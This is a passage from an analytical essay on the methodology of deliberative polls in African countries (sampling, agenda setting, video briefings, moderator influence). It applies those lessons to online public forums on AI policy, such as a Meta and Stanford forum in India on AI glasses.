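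Tamale's sample was more representative by sex, with men making up 48 percent of participants, close to their actual share of the city's population. Chen describes the sample as representative, but Participedia's *Tamale Deliberative Poll (Ghana)* (2016), an entry in a crowdsourced encyclopedia of public participation, reports that 27.9 percent of participants had never been to school, compared with 40.6 percent of the population in the 2010 census. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but some of it may arise because the census figure is for the total population, which could include children too young for school. Comparing participants with adults alone would help check this.

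Participedia also reports that business owners made up 33.2 percent of the sample but 2.4 percent of the census. That gap seems too large to be a sampling error. More likely, the poll counted market traders as business owners and the census did not. If the schooling gap is real, though, the participants were somewhat better educated than the city's population, as one would expect if the roster missed recent migrants and people in informal housing.

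### Representing a district and representing a country

None of these four samples represents a country. The Ugandan polls can support conclusions about two districts of around 200,000 people each, and the Ghanaian poll about one city. The Malawian poll does not even represent the district of Nsanje, because the researchers chose the two of its nine areas that floods had hit hardest. That was the right choice for a poll on flood policy, but it means the results don't represent the views of Malawians in general, or even of rural Malawians.

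The Malawian sample has a similar difficulty within it. The researchers aimed for 240 people in each area, but the 2018 census counted 7,643 inhabitants in the lowland and 33,679 in the upland. About half of the participants therefore came from the lowland, which had less than a fifth of the combined population. The researchers do not mention any weighting. Since the two areas disagreed sharply about relocation, the separate results are much more informative than the combined averages.

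Another complication is that all of these samples came in clusters. It is cheaper to interview 40 households in one group village than one household in each of 40, but neighbours tend to have similar lives and similar opinions, so the fortieth interview adds less than the first. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (people per cluster − 1) × correlation within clusters

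The Malawian researchers planned for a 7-point margin of error, but their formula assumed a simple random sample, so the real margin was probably wider. If the correlation between neighbours' answers were a modest 0.05, then with 40 people per cluster the design effect would be 1 + 39 × 0.05, or 2.95. The margin of error grows by the square root of the design effect, about 1.7, so the 7-point margin would become 12 points.

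National samples are possible, however. Mongolia's national statistical office drew the sample for the 2017 poll on the constitution. Interviewers surveyed 1,515 people, and 669 of them (44 percent) came to deliberate. That is about half the yield in Tamale, but the two figures may not be comparable, because organisers sometimes survey more people than they mean to invite. A simple random sample of 669 people has a margin of error of just under 4 points. For a sample of nearly 800, the number who took part in the 2023 poll, the margin is about 3.5.

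Lower turnout increases the risk that attrition will bias a poll's sample, but it also makes that bias much easier to detect because there are more non-participants to compare with participants. In Mongolia, researchers can compare 669 participants with 846 people who stayed at home, so a difference of about 5 percentage points on a yes-or-no question would be statistically significant. In Tamale, where fewer people stayed at home, the difference would have to be 18 points.

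Tanzania is a harder test than Mongolia because it is much poorer and, according to the organisers, its people are mostly rural and have little schooling. In *How should Tanzania use its natural gas?*, Birdsall, Fishkin and colleagues (2018) report on what they call the first nationally representative deliberative poll in Africa. They surveyed 2,001 people in 20 districts and then, in April 2015, brought nearly 400 of them to Dar es Salaam for two days. A survey company had to get everyone there on the same day, which Birdsall and colleagues call a "daunting task".

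The organisers invited only part of the sample of 2,001 and kept the rest for comparison, so here too 400 divided by 2,001 is not a response rate. To deal with absentees, they estimated intention-to-treat effects, comparing everyone assigned to deliberate, including people who never turned up, with everyone assigned to another group. If keen people are more likely to attend, comparing only attenders would mix up the effect of deliberation with the effect of being keen. The method avoids this problem when estimating how much deliberation changes opinion, but it does not guarantee that those who attended were a fair sample of Tanzanians.

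The Tanzanian poll shows that a national face-to-face sample is feasible in a poor country if the organiser has enough money and patience. The poll had three funders, including the Gates Foundation, and a research team on two continents. A company that wanted such samples in ten countries would have to run ten operations like this, which helps explain why AI developers have recruited participants online.

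### Recruiting online for forums on AI

In November 2025 Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a Community Forum in India on AI wearables, mainly glasses that can record and interpret what the wearer sees. The 261 participants deliberated in Hindi by live video. In its report, the lab describes them as representative of India's general population.

The lab's own figures make this very hard to accept. Only 17.6 percent of the participants were rural, though nearly two-thirds of India's population is. About 45 percent had a university degree, several times the share among Indian adults. Half a percent were illiterate, whereas Chen puts the share in Tamale at about a third. Only 2.3 percent were 65 or older. Many were also heavy AI users, with 36.8 percent spending one to three hours a day with AI tools for work or study.

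Men made up 61.8 percent of the participants according to the body of the report, a larger share than in Bududa, but the appendix gives 61.8 percent as the share of women. This is probably a labelling mistake, but either way one sex outnumbers the other by more than three to two. Some of the percentages also don't correspond to a whole number of people out of 261, so the lab may have weighted them, though it doesn't mention this. If it did, the sample differed this much from the population even after weighting.

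The report does not state how the organisers found these people, how many they invited or how many dropped out, so readers cannot calculate a yield to compare with the 85 percent from Tamale. The organisers may have used a commercial panel, a pool of people who have signed up to take surveys for a reward, as many online surveys do. If so, the sample could include only Indians who had already joined the panel.

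The lab does compare participants with a control group. The two groups had similar ages and a similar mix of urban and rural residents, and the same sex made up 61.8 percent of each. This shows only that the groups resembled each other, although the lab presents it under the heading of demographic representativeness. A statistical test found no difference in sex ratio because both groups were equally lopsided, and comparing them can't show whom the recruitment missed. Participants had slightly but significantly more education than the controls, so even among people who could be recruited for such a forum, the better educated were more likely to end up deliberating.

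Some of the exclusion comes from the format, because live video requires a device with a camera and microphone, a steady connection and somewhere quiet to talk. Where a family shares one smartphone, the person who controls it may decide who takes part, much as the person at the door did in Uganda. Language excludes more people. In the 2011 census, fewer than half of Indians named Hindi as their mother tongue, though many others speak it as a second language. A forum held only in Hindi will have few participants from the south of the country, but it still reaches more people than OpenAI's exercise, which required participants to read English.

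The problem also arises outside India. *Deliberative Polling in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Ciesla and Siu, 2023) discusses polls held in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa in December 2022, on the lab's online platform, with several hundred participants in all. Such polls cover a whole country, unlike Tamale's, but include only people with internet access. National samples of that size also have wide margins of error.

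The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for digital technology, estimated in *Facts and Figures 2025* that 74 percent of the world's population used the internet, so recruiting only online would leave out about a quarter of people. The share was higher for men (77 percent) than women (71 percent), and higher in urban areas (85 percent) than rural ones (58 percent). The gap was widest by income, with 94 percent online in high-income countries and 23 percent in low-income countries. These figures count anyone who has been online in the past three months, perhaps on a borrowed phone, and far fewer people could sit through a long video discussion.

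The damage this does depends on two things, how many people the method excludes and how different they are:

bias = share excluded × (mean of those covered − mean of those excluded)

The formula holds because the population's average is a weighted average of the two groups' averages. Suppose that 45 percent of a country's adults cannot be reached online, and that a proposal has the support of 60 percent of those who can be reached and 40 percent of those who can't. True support is then 0.55 × 60 + 0.45 × 40, or 51 percent, but a perfect survey of the connected population would show 60 percent. The bias is 9 points, which is 0.45 times the 20-point gap between the groups, and it makes a nearly even split look like a clear majority.

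The ordinary margin of error does not include this bias. For 261 people, the margin is about 6 points, smaller than the 9-point bias. Recruiting ten times as many people in the same way would shrink the margin to about 2 points but leave the bias at 9. In a low-income country, where about 77 percent of people are offline, the same 20-point gap would produce a bias of about 15 points. Tamale's absentees were only 14 percent of those interviewed, so a 20-point gap between them and the participants would have moved the result by less than 3 points.

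How well an online sample represents the public therefore depends on how much the views of people online and offline differ, which nobody can measure without asking the people who are offline. One could argue that the difference is small, because most people, whether farmers or engineers, have never thought about rules for AI glasses. The Indian forum offers some support for this. The lab found no significant differences between urban and rural participants on any proposal. Education made a significant difference to only one, on whether users should control what the glasses capture. People with a diploma rated it 9.59 out of 10 and those who had not finished secondary school 7.36, so both groups were in favour.

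This evidence is weaker than it looks. The forum had about 46 rural participants, so on a yes-or-no question, a test was likely to detect a difference between them and everyone else only if it was at least about 16 percentage points. These participants also had video connections and enough interest in AI to join, so they may have more in common with a student in Delhi than with a neighbour who has never been online. That neighbour has good reason to see AI glasses differently, because someone who will never own a pair encounters them only as a bystander and gains nothing from a rule that favours the wearer.

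Weighting could restore the balance between rural and urban participants, but the results would be less precise. To raise the rural share from 17.6 to 63 percent, each of the 46 rural participants would have to count about 3.6 times and each of the others less than half. Because the results would depend so heavily on those 46 people, the sample would be only as informative as one of about 108, and the margin of error would rise from 6 points to more than 9. Weighting also could not make up for the absence of people without a connection, because they had no chance of selection.

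A better remedy would be to recruit people whether or not they have a device or internet access, since the method doesn't require participants to own the device they use. Organisers could draw households and adults as the teams in Tamale and Nsanje did, interview them at home, and then lend them tablets in a school or clinic with a reliable connection. They would need to list each household's members more carefully than the Ugandan interviewers could, perhaps by asking a woman as well as a man. This would cost far more than an online panel, but less than taking 400 people across Tanzania.

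## Setting the agenda and briefing people who cannot read

Participants can rate only the proposals they are given. In the African polls, advisory groups of officials, academics and charity workers decided which proposals to include, and the organisers then had to explain them to participants who often could not read. A narrow list or a one-sided briefing could mislead participants even if they matched the population exactly.

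### Who wrote the proposals

In Uganda, researchers at Makerere University ran focus groups and interviewed people who knew the two districts well. An advisory group then drew up 36 policy options. The organisers in Tamale used a similar process. Daily Post's *ResilientAfrica Network conducts Deliberative Poll in Tamale* reports that they also held a forum the year before, where invited experts agreed on the main issues. In Nsanje, the researchers themselves made the first list by reviewing past responses to floods, there and elsewhere, and noting the pros and cons of each. They then asked their advisory group which options were feasible and what was missing.

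| Poll | Source of the first ideas | Members of the advisory group | Proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bududa and Butaleja | Focus groups and interviews | Academics, local and national officials, charities | 36 |
| Tamale | Focus groups, interviews and a forum | 11 people from two charities, a regional development authority, the city assembly and universities, plus a chief | 40 |
| Nsanje | Researchers' review of earlier programmes | 28 people from ministries, the district council, the local MP's office, charities and community groups, plus political and community leaders | 32 |

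Residents had an earlier say in Uganda and Tamale than in Nsanje. It is hard to tell how much difference this made, because neither Fishkin and colleagues nor Chirawurah and colleagues trace particular proposals back to the focus groups or describe the ideas that the advisory groups dropped. *A Deliberative Rural Community Consultation to Assess Support for Flood Risk Management* cites guidance that a deliberative poll suits organisers who already know their questions. Other methods, such as a search conference, let participants help set the questions.

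Chirawurah and colleagues recommend involving officials because officials know which proposals the authorities could carry out, and are more likely to act on the results of a poll they helped to design. Their advice can also keep participants from wasting time on proposals that nobody can implement. But officials who judge which proposals are feasible can also keep unwelcome ones off the list, and the survey results would not show that these were missing.

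The choice of subject may reflect who funded and ran the polls. USAID, then the US government's main aid agency, funded those in Uganda, Ghana and Malawi. University "resilience innovation labs" ran all of them, so the polls were likely to concern disasters and other threats to poor communities. The Malawian study states that its funders had no role in the design, and there is no sign that USAID wrote or vetoed any proposal. But a funding theme can still narrow an agenda. The organisers' policy brief from Tamale, ResilientAfrica Network's *Eco-Safe Toilet Technology for Efficient Waste Management, Water Recycling and Reuse*, describes more than half of the city's people as unemployed, yet none of the 40 proposals that residents rated was to create paid jobs. The proposals on livelihoods were mostly about growing food, saving and borrowing.

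### How the list can settle the result

In Tamale, all 40 proposals averaged above the midpoint of 5, ranging from 6.79 to 9.46 before deliberation and from 7.64 to 9.71 after it. Chirawurah and colleagues concede that the arguments in favour were mostly stronger than those against. They call this a limitation and attribute it to the committee's success in finding practical answers to urgent problems.

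The wording probably contributed as well. Of the 40 proposals, 18 begin with "promote" and eight with "provide", and only three would ban anything. The survey listed no costs, and participants could give every proposal a 10. Few people will oppose a handwashing campaign in schools if they aren't asked what the city should give up to pay for it. The lowest-rated proposal in both surveys was a ban on plastic carrier bags, one of the few that would have inconvenienced almost everyone.

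One question did force participants to weigh food production against health. Many people in Tamale grow vegetables with untreated waste water, which produces more food but spreads diseases such as cholera. Participants placed themselves on a scale from 0 (growing as much as possible, even with water from toilets) to 10 (using only clean water, even if that meant fewer vegetables). The average rose from 9.04 before deliberation to 9.53 after it. But farmers, who had the most to lose, made up only 10.1 percent of the participants, according to Participedia, while 17.6 percent of the city's population worked in agriculture.

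When every proposal is popular, most of the information is in how they rank, but in Tamale the top ten were all within 0.4 points of each other. A better test would give each participant a fixed budget to divide among the proposals, so that giving more to one would leave less for the others.

Vague proposals let the organisers decide afterwards what people voted for. Participants in Tamale gave an average rating of 9.48 to promoting "environmentally-friendly toilets" in all houses. ResilientAfrica Network used this result to recommend that local authorities form partnerships around one product, the Eco-Safe toilet, although someone was already promoting a rival design in the city. The survey had mentioned neither design, so the rating cannot show which one residents would prefer or whether they would pay for it.

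Participants in Uganda, by contrast, reached conclusions that district officials did not share. The officials had been merging schools and closing small health centres to have fewer, better ones. Participants in Bududa ranked having more village clinics second of 36 options and having one-classroom schools in remote areas third. Long journeys kept sick people from treatment and young children from school, and parents feared that girls might be assaulted on the way. Fishkin and colleagues report that the officials were receptive to these arguments.

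This is good evidence that the participants were not just approving official policy. However, they could disagree with it only because the alternatives were on the list. They also rated a nearby clinic without having to accept worse equipment in return. Fishkin and colleagues acknowledge that there are arguments on both sides, but the one direct trade-off they report is between roads and bridges. The poll therefore shows that people wanted services closer to home, but not how much quality they would have given up to get them.

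On resettlement, the agenda in Bududa stayed close to government policy. A 2010 national policy already included resettlement, bans on living in high-risk areas, compensation and early-warning systems, and participants discussed much the same measures. Neema and colleagues ask why resettlement had failed and conclude that poor consultation had left people without the reasons for it. They found that participants agreed with most of the government's options but did not understand the rationale and doubted that the government would pay compensation. The summary in People Powered's *Deliberative polling in Uganda* starts from a similar point, that communities "continue to encroach on high-risk zones" despite official directives.

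Another explanation is that the policy was a bad deal for the people it moved. Neema and colleagues themselves report that the government relocated them from fertile highlands to a distant lowland district with poorer soil, where the local people did not share the circumcision ceremony central to the newcomers' culture. Many went back. Organisers who assume that residents resist a policy because they lack information may write a briefing meant to persuade them.

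The agenda in Nsanje gave participants more opportunity to reject proposals. It even included the government's existing policy of withholding social services from the lowland to force people out. Both communities rated that option below 5, and the lowland participants also rated every other relocation option below 5. So even when officials and professionals draw up most of the agenda, deliberation can produce a result the authorities do not want, as long as the agenda includes the policy people object to.

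The Nsanje ranking is less convincing. Of the 32 options, the top five were by-laws against child marriage, savings groups for women, free family planning, security for women and girls in evacuation centres, and cash payments for poor families who enrol their children in school. Only the one on evacuation centres directly concerns floods. *A Deliberative Rural Community Consultation to Assess Support for Flood Risk Management* calls this surprising and concludes that public health is central to flood policy. A simpler explanation is that the advisory group mixed proposals that hardly anyone opposed with contested ones, such as a dyke that people in the lowland wanted and people in the upland increasingly doubted. On a scale that left out costs, the uncontested proposals would rank highest whatever people thought about floods.

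### Briefing people by video

Organisers replaced or supplemented the usual briefing booklet with a short video. They also read the survey questions aloud, which in Uganda took 35 to 40 minutes per interview. Participants in Bududa talked in Lumasaba, the local language. Accounts of Tamale differ. Participedia criticises the organisers for holding the discussions in English, while Chirawurah and colleagues mention that the moderators knew the local language. The second account is easier to believe, because more than a quarter of the participants had never been to school and could hardly have debated sanitation in English for two days.

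A video can reach everyone, but it leaves little time for each proposal. In Nsanje, the 15-minute video covered 32 options, which left about 28 seconds for each, including the arguments on both sides. Participants who could read still had an advantage because they could return to a written version. Those who could not had to remember what they had heard or rely on the moderator, the experts and their neighbours.

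Kaiping Chen, a communication researcher, analysed the Tamale video in detail. Chirawurah and colleagues say it lasted 15 minutes, while Chen says 21. About half the speakers she lists were ordinary residents and workers, including a water seller, a toilet attendant, a market trader and a car-wash operator who recycled his water. The others were mainly officials, academics, health workers and technical specialists. Chen argues that officials and academics supplied mainly technical knowledge, while residents added local knowledge, such as cultural values, habits and practical experience. Video also suits people with little schooling, who may follow a neighbour's account of a polluted dam more easily than a table of figures.

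Having many kinds of speakers does not guarantee balanced arguments, though. By Chen's account, the speakers mostly described problems and recommended solutions, and a narrator summarised the case for and against at the end. The case for the proposals was that they would reduce disease, improve health, clean up the environment and lower the cost of health care. The case against was that they might need more energy, some people might not like plants beside their houses, and attitudes to sanitation would have to change, though the last point is hardly an objection. Chen's summary includes nothing about the cost to the city or the gardeners who would lose their income if the city banned waste water. Participants had to think of these points themselves. They did raise some of them, and one participant warned that the ban would "end people's jobs".

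The experts who answered questions were not very independent either. The Presiding Member of the city assembly sat on the advisory committee and spoke in the video. Chen had to identify the panelists from how moderators addressed them, and concludes that a presiding member also answered questions on both days. Participants who wanted to question the assembly's plans therefore had to ask a panel that included one of its members. Most of the other experts were professors, at least one of them from the University for Development Studies, which ran the poll. Two of the academics in the video were also from that university. The video did, however, include criticism of the assembly, such as a complaint that a whole market had only one waste container.

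It is hard to tell how much the video shaped opinion. One of its main messages was that the city should encourage backyard farming, and support for training in backyard gardening rose more than support for any other proposal, from 7.14 to 8.34. The video also mentioned village savings and loans, but support for these barely changed. In one group that Chen examined, people worried that borrowers would run away with the money and suggested local savings centres known as *susu*, where people deposit their own money. So participants did not accept everything they saw, and their support for backyard gardens may have risen because the arguments were good.

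### How participants reasoned

Chen also studied the transcripts of all 15 discussion groups in Tamale. She divided them into about 3,000 speech acts, each being everything one participant said before the next one spoke. Two coders hand-classified 422 speech acts from two randomly chosen groups, and software classified the rest. The figures below come from the hand-coded sample.

Participants gave a reason for 90 percent of the 320 opinions they expressed. Over a third of these reasoned opinions also included a condition, an assumption or a way to improve the proposal. One participant thought backyard poultry would be worthwhile only if agricultural officers came to show people how to keep the birds. Participants also disagreed with each other. When one person supported public education about sanitation through the media, another argued that strengthening the sanitary officers would be better,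 because neighbours would learn from seeing someone penalised.

These findings are a serious problem for Hardin's view that only intellectuals can deliberate. But Chen's measure records whether people gave a reason, not whether it was true, so the findings do not show that the reasoning was sound. One participant opposed the ban on waste water because "we eat such vegetables always and nothing happens". That reason is based on experience, but it is a poor guide to the risk of cholera. The standard was also fairly low, since it was enough to say that backyard farming is important because a family can sell some of the produce.

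Participants also responded to each other less than the word "deliberation" suggests. Only 38 of the 422 speech acts, or 9 percent, were replies to someone else's opinion or question. All but one of these replies had some substance, but people seem to have mostly stated their views in turn. Chen's figures come from two groups, and the transcripts came from Fishkin, who encouraged the research, so a replication by someone with no connection to the poll would be useful.

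### What participants learned

The Tamale organisers tested knowledge with five multiple-choice questions, which they asked before and after the event.

| Question | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| How Tamale compares with other cities in unemployment | 24.1% | 33.5% |
| Which disease kills most people in Ghana (malaria) | 31.0% | 46.5% |
| How much more densely populated Tamale is than its region | 8.6% | 24.5% |
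| What share of Tamale has drinkable water daily | 21.6% | 37.6% |
| How many people use open drains, paid toilets or open defecation | 40.0% | 45.3% |
| All five | 25.1% | 37.5% |

Chirawurah and colleagues write that all five scores rose significantly, but in their own table the increase on the sanitation question is not significant (p = 0.205). If nobody had learned anything about sanitation, a change at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in five. The other four increases and the overall rise of 12.4 points are statistically significant.

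The rise is real, but the final level is low. On average, participants answered 1.3 of the five questions correctly before deliberation and 1.9 afterwards. Some of those answers must have been lucky. One question had at least five possible answers, and if they all did, a person who guessed every time would score 20 percent. Suppose that everyone who did not know an answer guessed:

score = share who know + (1 − share who know) ÷ 5

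A score of 37.5 percent would then mean that about 22 percent of participants knew the answer to a typical question, up from about 6 percent. This is a rough estimate. Participants at first scored well below 20 percent on population density, so many of them must have said that they didn't know or shared the same wrong belief. If few people guessed, the true share would be closer to 37.5 percent.

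After two days of deliberation, most participants still gave the wrong answer to each question. They ranked a plan to control mosquitoes second out of 40, although fewer than half of them could identify malaria as the country's biggest killer. Describing them as "informed" would probably lead a reader to think they knew more than this, but "better informed than before" is fair. The poll had no control group, so some participants may also have looked up the answers or asked about them after the first interview.

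The test may have been too hard on residents. People can judge whether a school should have a rainwater tank without knowing that Tamale is about twelve times as densely populated as its region. Residents also knew things that no question covered, for example that children who go home for a drink during break often don't return to school. Remembering several possible answers after hearing them is harder than reading them, so the interviews may have understated what people knew. A better test would ask about the main consequences of each proposal, such as who would pay for it and who would lose. The Nsanje study reports no knowledge test and bases its conclusion that participants understood the options on the ratings.

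### What changes when the subject is AI

Participants' experience made up for many of the gaps in these briefings. Anyone in Tamale could check a claim about rubbish collection against the state of the nearest market. Few people can check how a chatbot chooses its answers or what happens to a recording from AI glasses, so a mistake or omission in a briefing about AI is more likely to go uncorrected in the discussion.

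This would matter less if the briefing came from someone with no stake in the result. But often only the company knows how its product works, and an independent committee would need its help to get the facts right. The company would then be in a similar position to the Tamale assembly, though participants would know far less about the subject and so be less able to challenge its account. Organisers could reduce the risk by having the company supply facts while its critics write the arguments against each proposal, and by publishing the proposals that the committee rejected.

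Focus groups are also less likely to supply the agenda. Farmers in Bududa could list their problems without help, but Americans in Anthropic's early trials were confused when asked to suggest chatbot rules without seeing examples. Someone has to provide a starting list, which makes it more important to include options the sponsor would dislike. A company sponsoring a forum on AI glasses could offer a long list of popular safeguards and never ask whether the glasses should record strangers. The safeguards might all score above 7, as the proposals in Tamale did, and the company could report strong public support.

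Abstract harms are harder to film than a polluted dam, but the Tamale video suggests a way to do it. A briefing on AI could show a farmer who followed a chatbot's bad advice on pesticide, a woman whose loan application a computer rejected, and a shopkeeper who used a chatbot to write to suppliers in English. Such stories would make the subject concrete, but they would also be persuasive, so choosing them would need as much scrutiny as choosing the arguments.

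Translation is harder for AI topics than it was for the African polls, where people already had everyday words for floods, latrines and clinics. In Hindi, "agent" is a familiar word for a human go-between, such as a travel or insurance agent. A participant who hears about an "AI agent" may imagine a person who uses AI, or expect the software to earn a commission. The Hindi word *gopniyata*, often used for "privacy" in official documents, is closer to "confidentiality" or "secrecy". Someone with nothing to hide might rate it as unimportant and still object to a stranger filming her in the street. Using the English word avoids a misleading translation, but participants may not understand it.

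Survey researchers commonly catch such problems in two ways. In back-translation, a second translator puts the text back into the original language, and the researchers compare the two versions. This works poorly for borrowed words, since "agent" will come back as "agent" whatever people understand by it. In cognitive interviews, researchers ask a few people to explain a question in their own words and describe how they reached an answer. For a forum on AI, organisers should hold these interviews before they record the video and include people who cannot read and have never used a chatbot. If a farmer in Nsanje cannot say what a proposal would change, organisers will learn very little from her rating about what she wants.

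## How far moderators and local leaders steer the outcome

A moderator decides who speaks next, when to move on to another topic and whether to bring up an argument that nobody has made. Even without stating an opinion, she can show the group which answers she likes. If moderators steer the discussion, the final survey partly reflects their opinions, however well the sample matches the population. The best evidence comes from two field experiments in Africa, in which people discussed how their country should use income from oil or gas. Discussion leaders had a very large influence in one experiment and almost none in the other.

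### Discussion leaders in São Tomé and Príncipe

In 2004, São Tomé and Príncipe, a small island state off the coast of Central Africa, held public meetings across the country on how to use the money it expected to earn from oil. *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations* (Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu, 2006) reports on an experiment in which the organisers randomly assigned leaders to these meetings.

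Without random assignment, organisers tend to match leaders to places. If they sent their most experienced leader to the most hostile town, nobody could tell whether an unusual result came from the leader or the town. Random assignment spreads the differences between towns across the leaders by chance. If one leader's meetings then keep reaching similar conclusions, and another leader's keep reaching different ones, the leaders are the likely cause.

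To measure leaders' influence, Humphreys and colleagues gave each leader a separate average in a statistical model and calculated how much of the variation in conclusions between meetings those averages explained. On many of the questions, leaders accounted for more than a third of the variation.

That share is easy to overstate, because even leaders with no influence would seem to explain something. The average of a handful of meetings varies by luck, and the model credits the luck to the leader. The share to expect from luck alone is:

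share = (number of leaders − 1) ÷ (number of meetings − 1)

If 20 leaders ran five meetings each, for example, they would appear to explain about 19 percent of the variation (19 ÷ 99) even if they influenced no one. Humphreys and colleagues have published separate notes on how to interpret the share and how uncertain it is. The evidence that leaders have an effect is therefore stronger than the evidence for its exact size.

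The method also understates leaders' influence, because it compares leaders only with each other. If every leader had favoured spending the money on schools and every meeting had followed their lead, the leaders would have explained none of the variation.

Leaders could have affected the recorded results in three ways. They could have persuaded people, which the researchers call suasion. Participants could have kept quiet about views they expected leaders to dislike. Or leaders could have misreported what the meeting concluded. Training might reduce persuasion, but only a private survey deals with the other two problems.

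### The case that deliberative polls are different

Fishkin and colleagues accept that such a finding would undermine public deliberation if it applied everywhere. They reply that the experiment differed from a deliberative poll, which recruits a random sample and trains its moderators not to argue for their own opinions. In São Tomé and Príncipe, the participants had chosen to attend, and the leaders seem to have been free to argue for their own opinions.

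The point about recruitment is the weaker of the two. Self-selection makes a meeting unrepresentative, but it does not explain why meetings under different leaders reached different conclusions, since the leaders were assigned at random. People who choose to attend may even hold firmer opinions than a random sample. If so, the same leaders would have influenced a random sample more.

The point about moderator training is much stronger. Moderators in the Ugandan polls learned to point out both sides of the argument in the briefing, bring out minority opinions and treat all contributions with equal respect. The groups also did not have to agree on anything, so moderators had no verdict to push for.

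But moderators may not have followed their instructions. Fishkin and colleagues mention in a note that the Ugandan organisers collected no survey data from the moderators, so nobody can check whether groups moved towards their moderator's opinion. The test for polarisation does not rule this out, because moderators who pulled their groups in different directions would produce a mixture of movements that looked like the result of healthy deliberation.

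The instructions also leave a moderator some discretion. If she has to make sure that a group hears the main arguments on both sides, she must decide which ones it has neglected. A moderator who thinks resettlement is sensible may be quicker to notice that nobody has mentioned the danger of landslides than the poor soil at the new site. She could therefore tilt the discussion even while following her training conscientiously.

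### What the Tanzanian poll measured

The organisers of the 2015 Tanzanian poll on natural gas set out to test how far moderators steer the outcome. According to *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse* (Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues, 2020), they surveyed the moderators about gas policy before the discussions. They then randomly assigned the 370 participants to 25 groups of about 15, and therefore to moderators, and reshuffled the groups halfway through the four sessions. The moderators were told to stay mostly passive, encouraging people to speak but expressing no opinion.

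In the main test, participants assigned to a moderator who favoured a policy ended up little or no more favourable to it themselves. For each unit by which a moderator was more favourable, participants were 0.023 units more favourable afterwards, with a standard error of 0.026. One unit is roughly one standard deviation of opinion. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.07, so the data are consistent only with a small effect or none. For comparison, the deliberation as a whole moved opinion on gas exports by 0.27 units.

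The test uses 1,044 observations, while the study's equivalent test of participants' influence on each other uses 1,437. Sandefur and colleagues do not explain the difference. Some moderators may not have completed the survey, and if those with the strongest opinions skipped it, the test would leave out the moderators most likely to steer a group.

The researchers also looked for self-censorship and misreporting. Independent note-takers sat in on the sessions and answered several survey questions for the group, based on the tone of the discussion, and the moderators gave their own summaries. If participants had been telling moderators what the moderators wanted to hear, the views they voiced in discussion should have been closer to the moderators' opinions than their private answers were.

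Sandefur and colleagues report no relationship between the moderators' earlier opinions and either set of summaries, the moderators' or the note-takers'. But one of the two coefficients in their table is −0.349 and highly significant, which means that where a moderator was more favourable to a policy, the summary made the group sound less favourable. The text and the column headings are inconsistent about which set of summaries this coefficient describes. Moderators who exaggerated support for their own side would be expected to produce the opposite result. Some may have overcorrected in trying to seem neutral. This does not affect the poll's main results, which come from the participants' own answers.

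The published version of the study, *Democratic Deliberation and the Resource Curse* (2022), again reports no evidence that moderators contaminated the results. Fishkin is one of its four authors, so the finding does not come from a neutral party. But the researchers registered their analysis plan in advance and released the data, which makes the finding much easier for sceptics to check.

This is good evidence that a deliberative poll in a poor country can avoid what happened in São Tomé and Príncipe, but it is less clear which part of the design prevented it. The Tanzanian organisers used a random sample, passive moderators, balanced briefings and private answers, and did not ask for a consensus. Any one of these might have been enough, or all might have been necessary, so an organiser who wants to save money cannot tell from this comparison which one is safe to drop.

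Interviewers in Tanzania telephoned participants for the final survey weeks after the event, when any wish to please the moderator had probably faded. In Uganda, Tamale and Nsanje, participants answered at the end of the event, when a moderator's influence could be stronger. Moderators may therefore have swayed those polls more than the Tanzanian result suggests.

### Moderators and chiefs in Tamale and Nsanje

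The moderators in Tamale were graduate students at the University for Development Studies, which ran the poll. Chirawurah and colleagues report that they were trained not to hint at their own positions. The social distance was still large, since more than a quarter of the participants had never been to school. Someone without schooling might take a student's nod as an educated person's approval, and might reasonably assume that the student agreed with the professors from the same university who appeared in the briefing video and on the expert panel.

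In Nsanje, 24 research assistants each moderated one group, with support from the researchers. They had more to do than the Tanzanian moderators because they led their groups through 32 policy options in two days, using the written briefing as a guide. A moderator with that schedule has to cut some discussions short. The Tanzanian finding applies best to moderators who intervene little, so it may not hold in Nsanje.

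Having someone other than the group's moderator conduct each final interview was a simple and sensible precaution, because a woman who had nodded along with a moderator for two days did not have to tell him that she disagreed. But if he had already changed her mind, or had cut off an argument that would have changed it, a different interviewer would record her view accurately without removing his influence on it.

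Local leaders can influence a poll without moderating the discussions. Chiefs and other leaders endorsed the events and helped choose the proposals, and some may have talked to participants beforehand. In Nsanje, two weeks passed between the baseline survey and the discussions, and the numbered cards made it easy to tell who had been chosen. If a chief used that time to tell people what to say, any resulting change in their answers would look like an effect of deliberation. A control group in the same villages would have helped detect this, but the study had none.

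The strong opposition to relocation in lowland Nsanje might partly reflect a chief's interests. The area is a "traditional authority", the territory of a senior chief, who might lose much of his standing if his people moved onto another chief's land. But the recorded discussions favour a simpler explanation, that residents had their own reasons to stay. In *A Deliberative Rural Community Consultation to Assess Support for Flood Risk Management*, one participant explains that people were born there, their parents died there, they can see the water rising in time to run, and the soil is very fertile. Residents could easily have reached these reasons without a chief's help, though a chief who opposed the move would probably use the same ones.

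Randomly assigning participants to groups gives some protection against the influence of local leaders. The participants in Nsanje came from 12 group villages and sat in 24 groups of about 20. If the organisers ignored home villages when they formed the groups, a typical participant would have sat with only one or two others from her own group village, and a headman would have had little authority over most of his listeners. In Tanzania, where participants came from 20 districts, random assignment would have placed the average participant with fewer than one other person from the same district. Village meetings lack this protection because everyone present lives under the same leaders and must keep dealing with them afterwards.

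### How steering would show in the numbers

Even without surveying the moderators, researchers can look for signs of influence by checking how similar the views are within each group. If people are assigned to groups at random, two members of the same group should be no more alike before the discussions than two people from different groups. If they are more alike afterwards, something that happened in the group must have caused it.

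Statisticians express this similarity as a correlation, ρ (rho), which is 0 if group members are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they all give the same answer. The similarity reduces the information in the sample through the same design effect as similarity between neighbours, but here the cluster is the discussion group.

In Tamale, 208 people met in 15 groups, an average of 13.9 per group. Suppose that ρ, the correlation between opinions within a group, was 0.1 after the discussions. The design effect would be 1 + 12.9 × 0.1, or about 2.29, and the 208 participants would provide as much information as 91 people who had made up their minds independently (208 ÷ 2.29). The margin of error on a yes-or-no question would rise from about 7 percentage points to 10.

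The table gives the equivalent number of independent people for each poll, using a low and a moderate value of ρ. Both values of ρ are assumptions, because the published accounts of these polls do not report the correlation.

| Poll | Deliberators | Groups | Equivalent if ρ = 0.02 | Equivalent if ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bududa | 201 | 14 | 159 | 86 |
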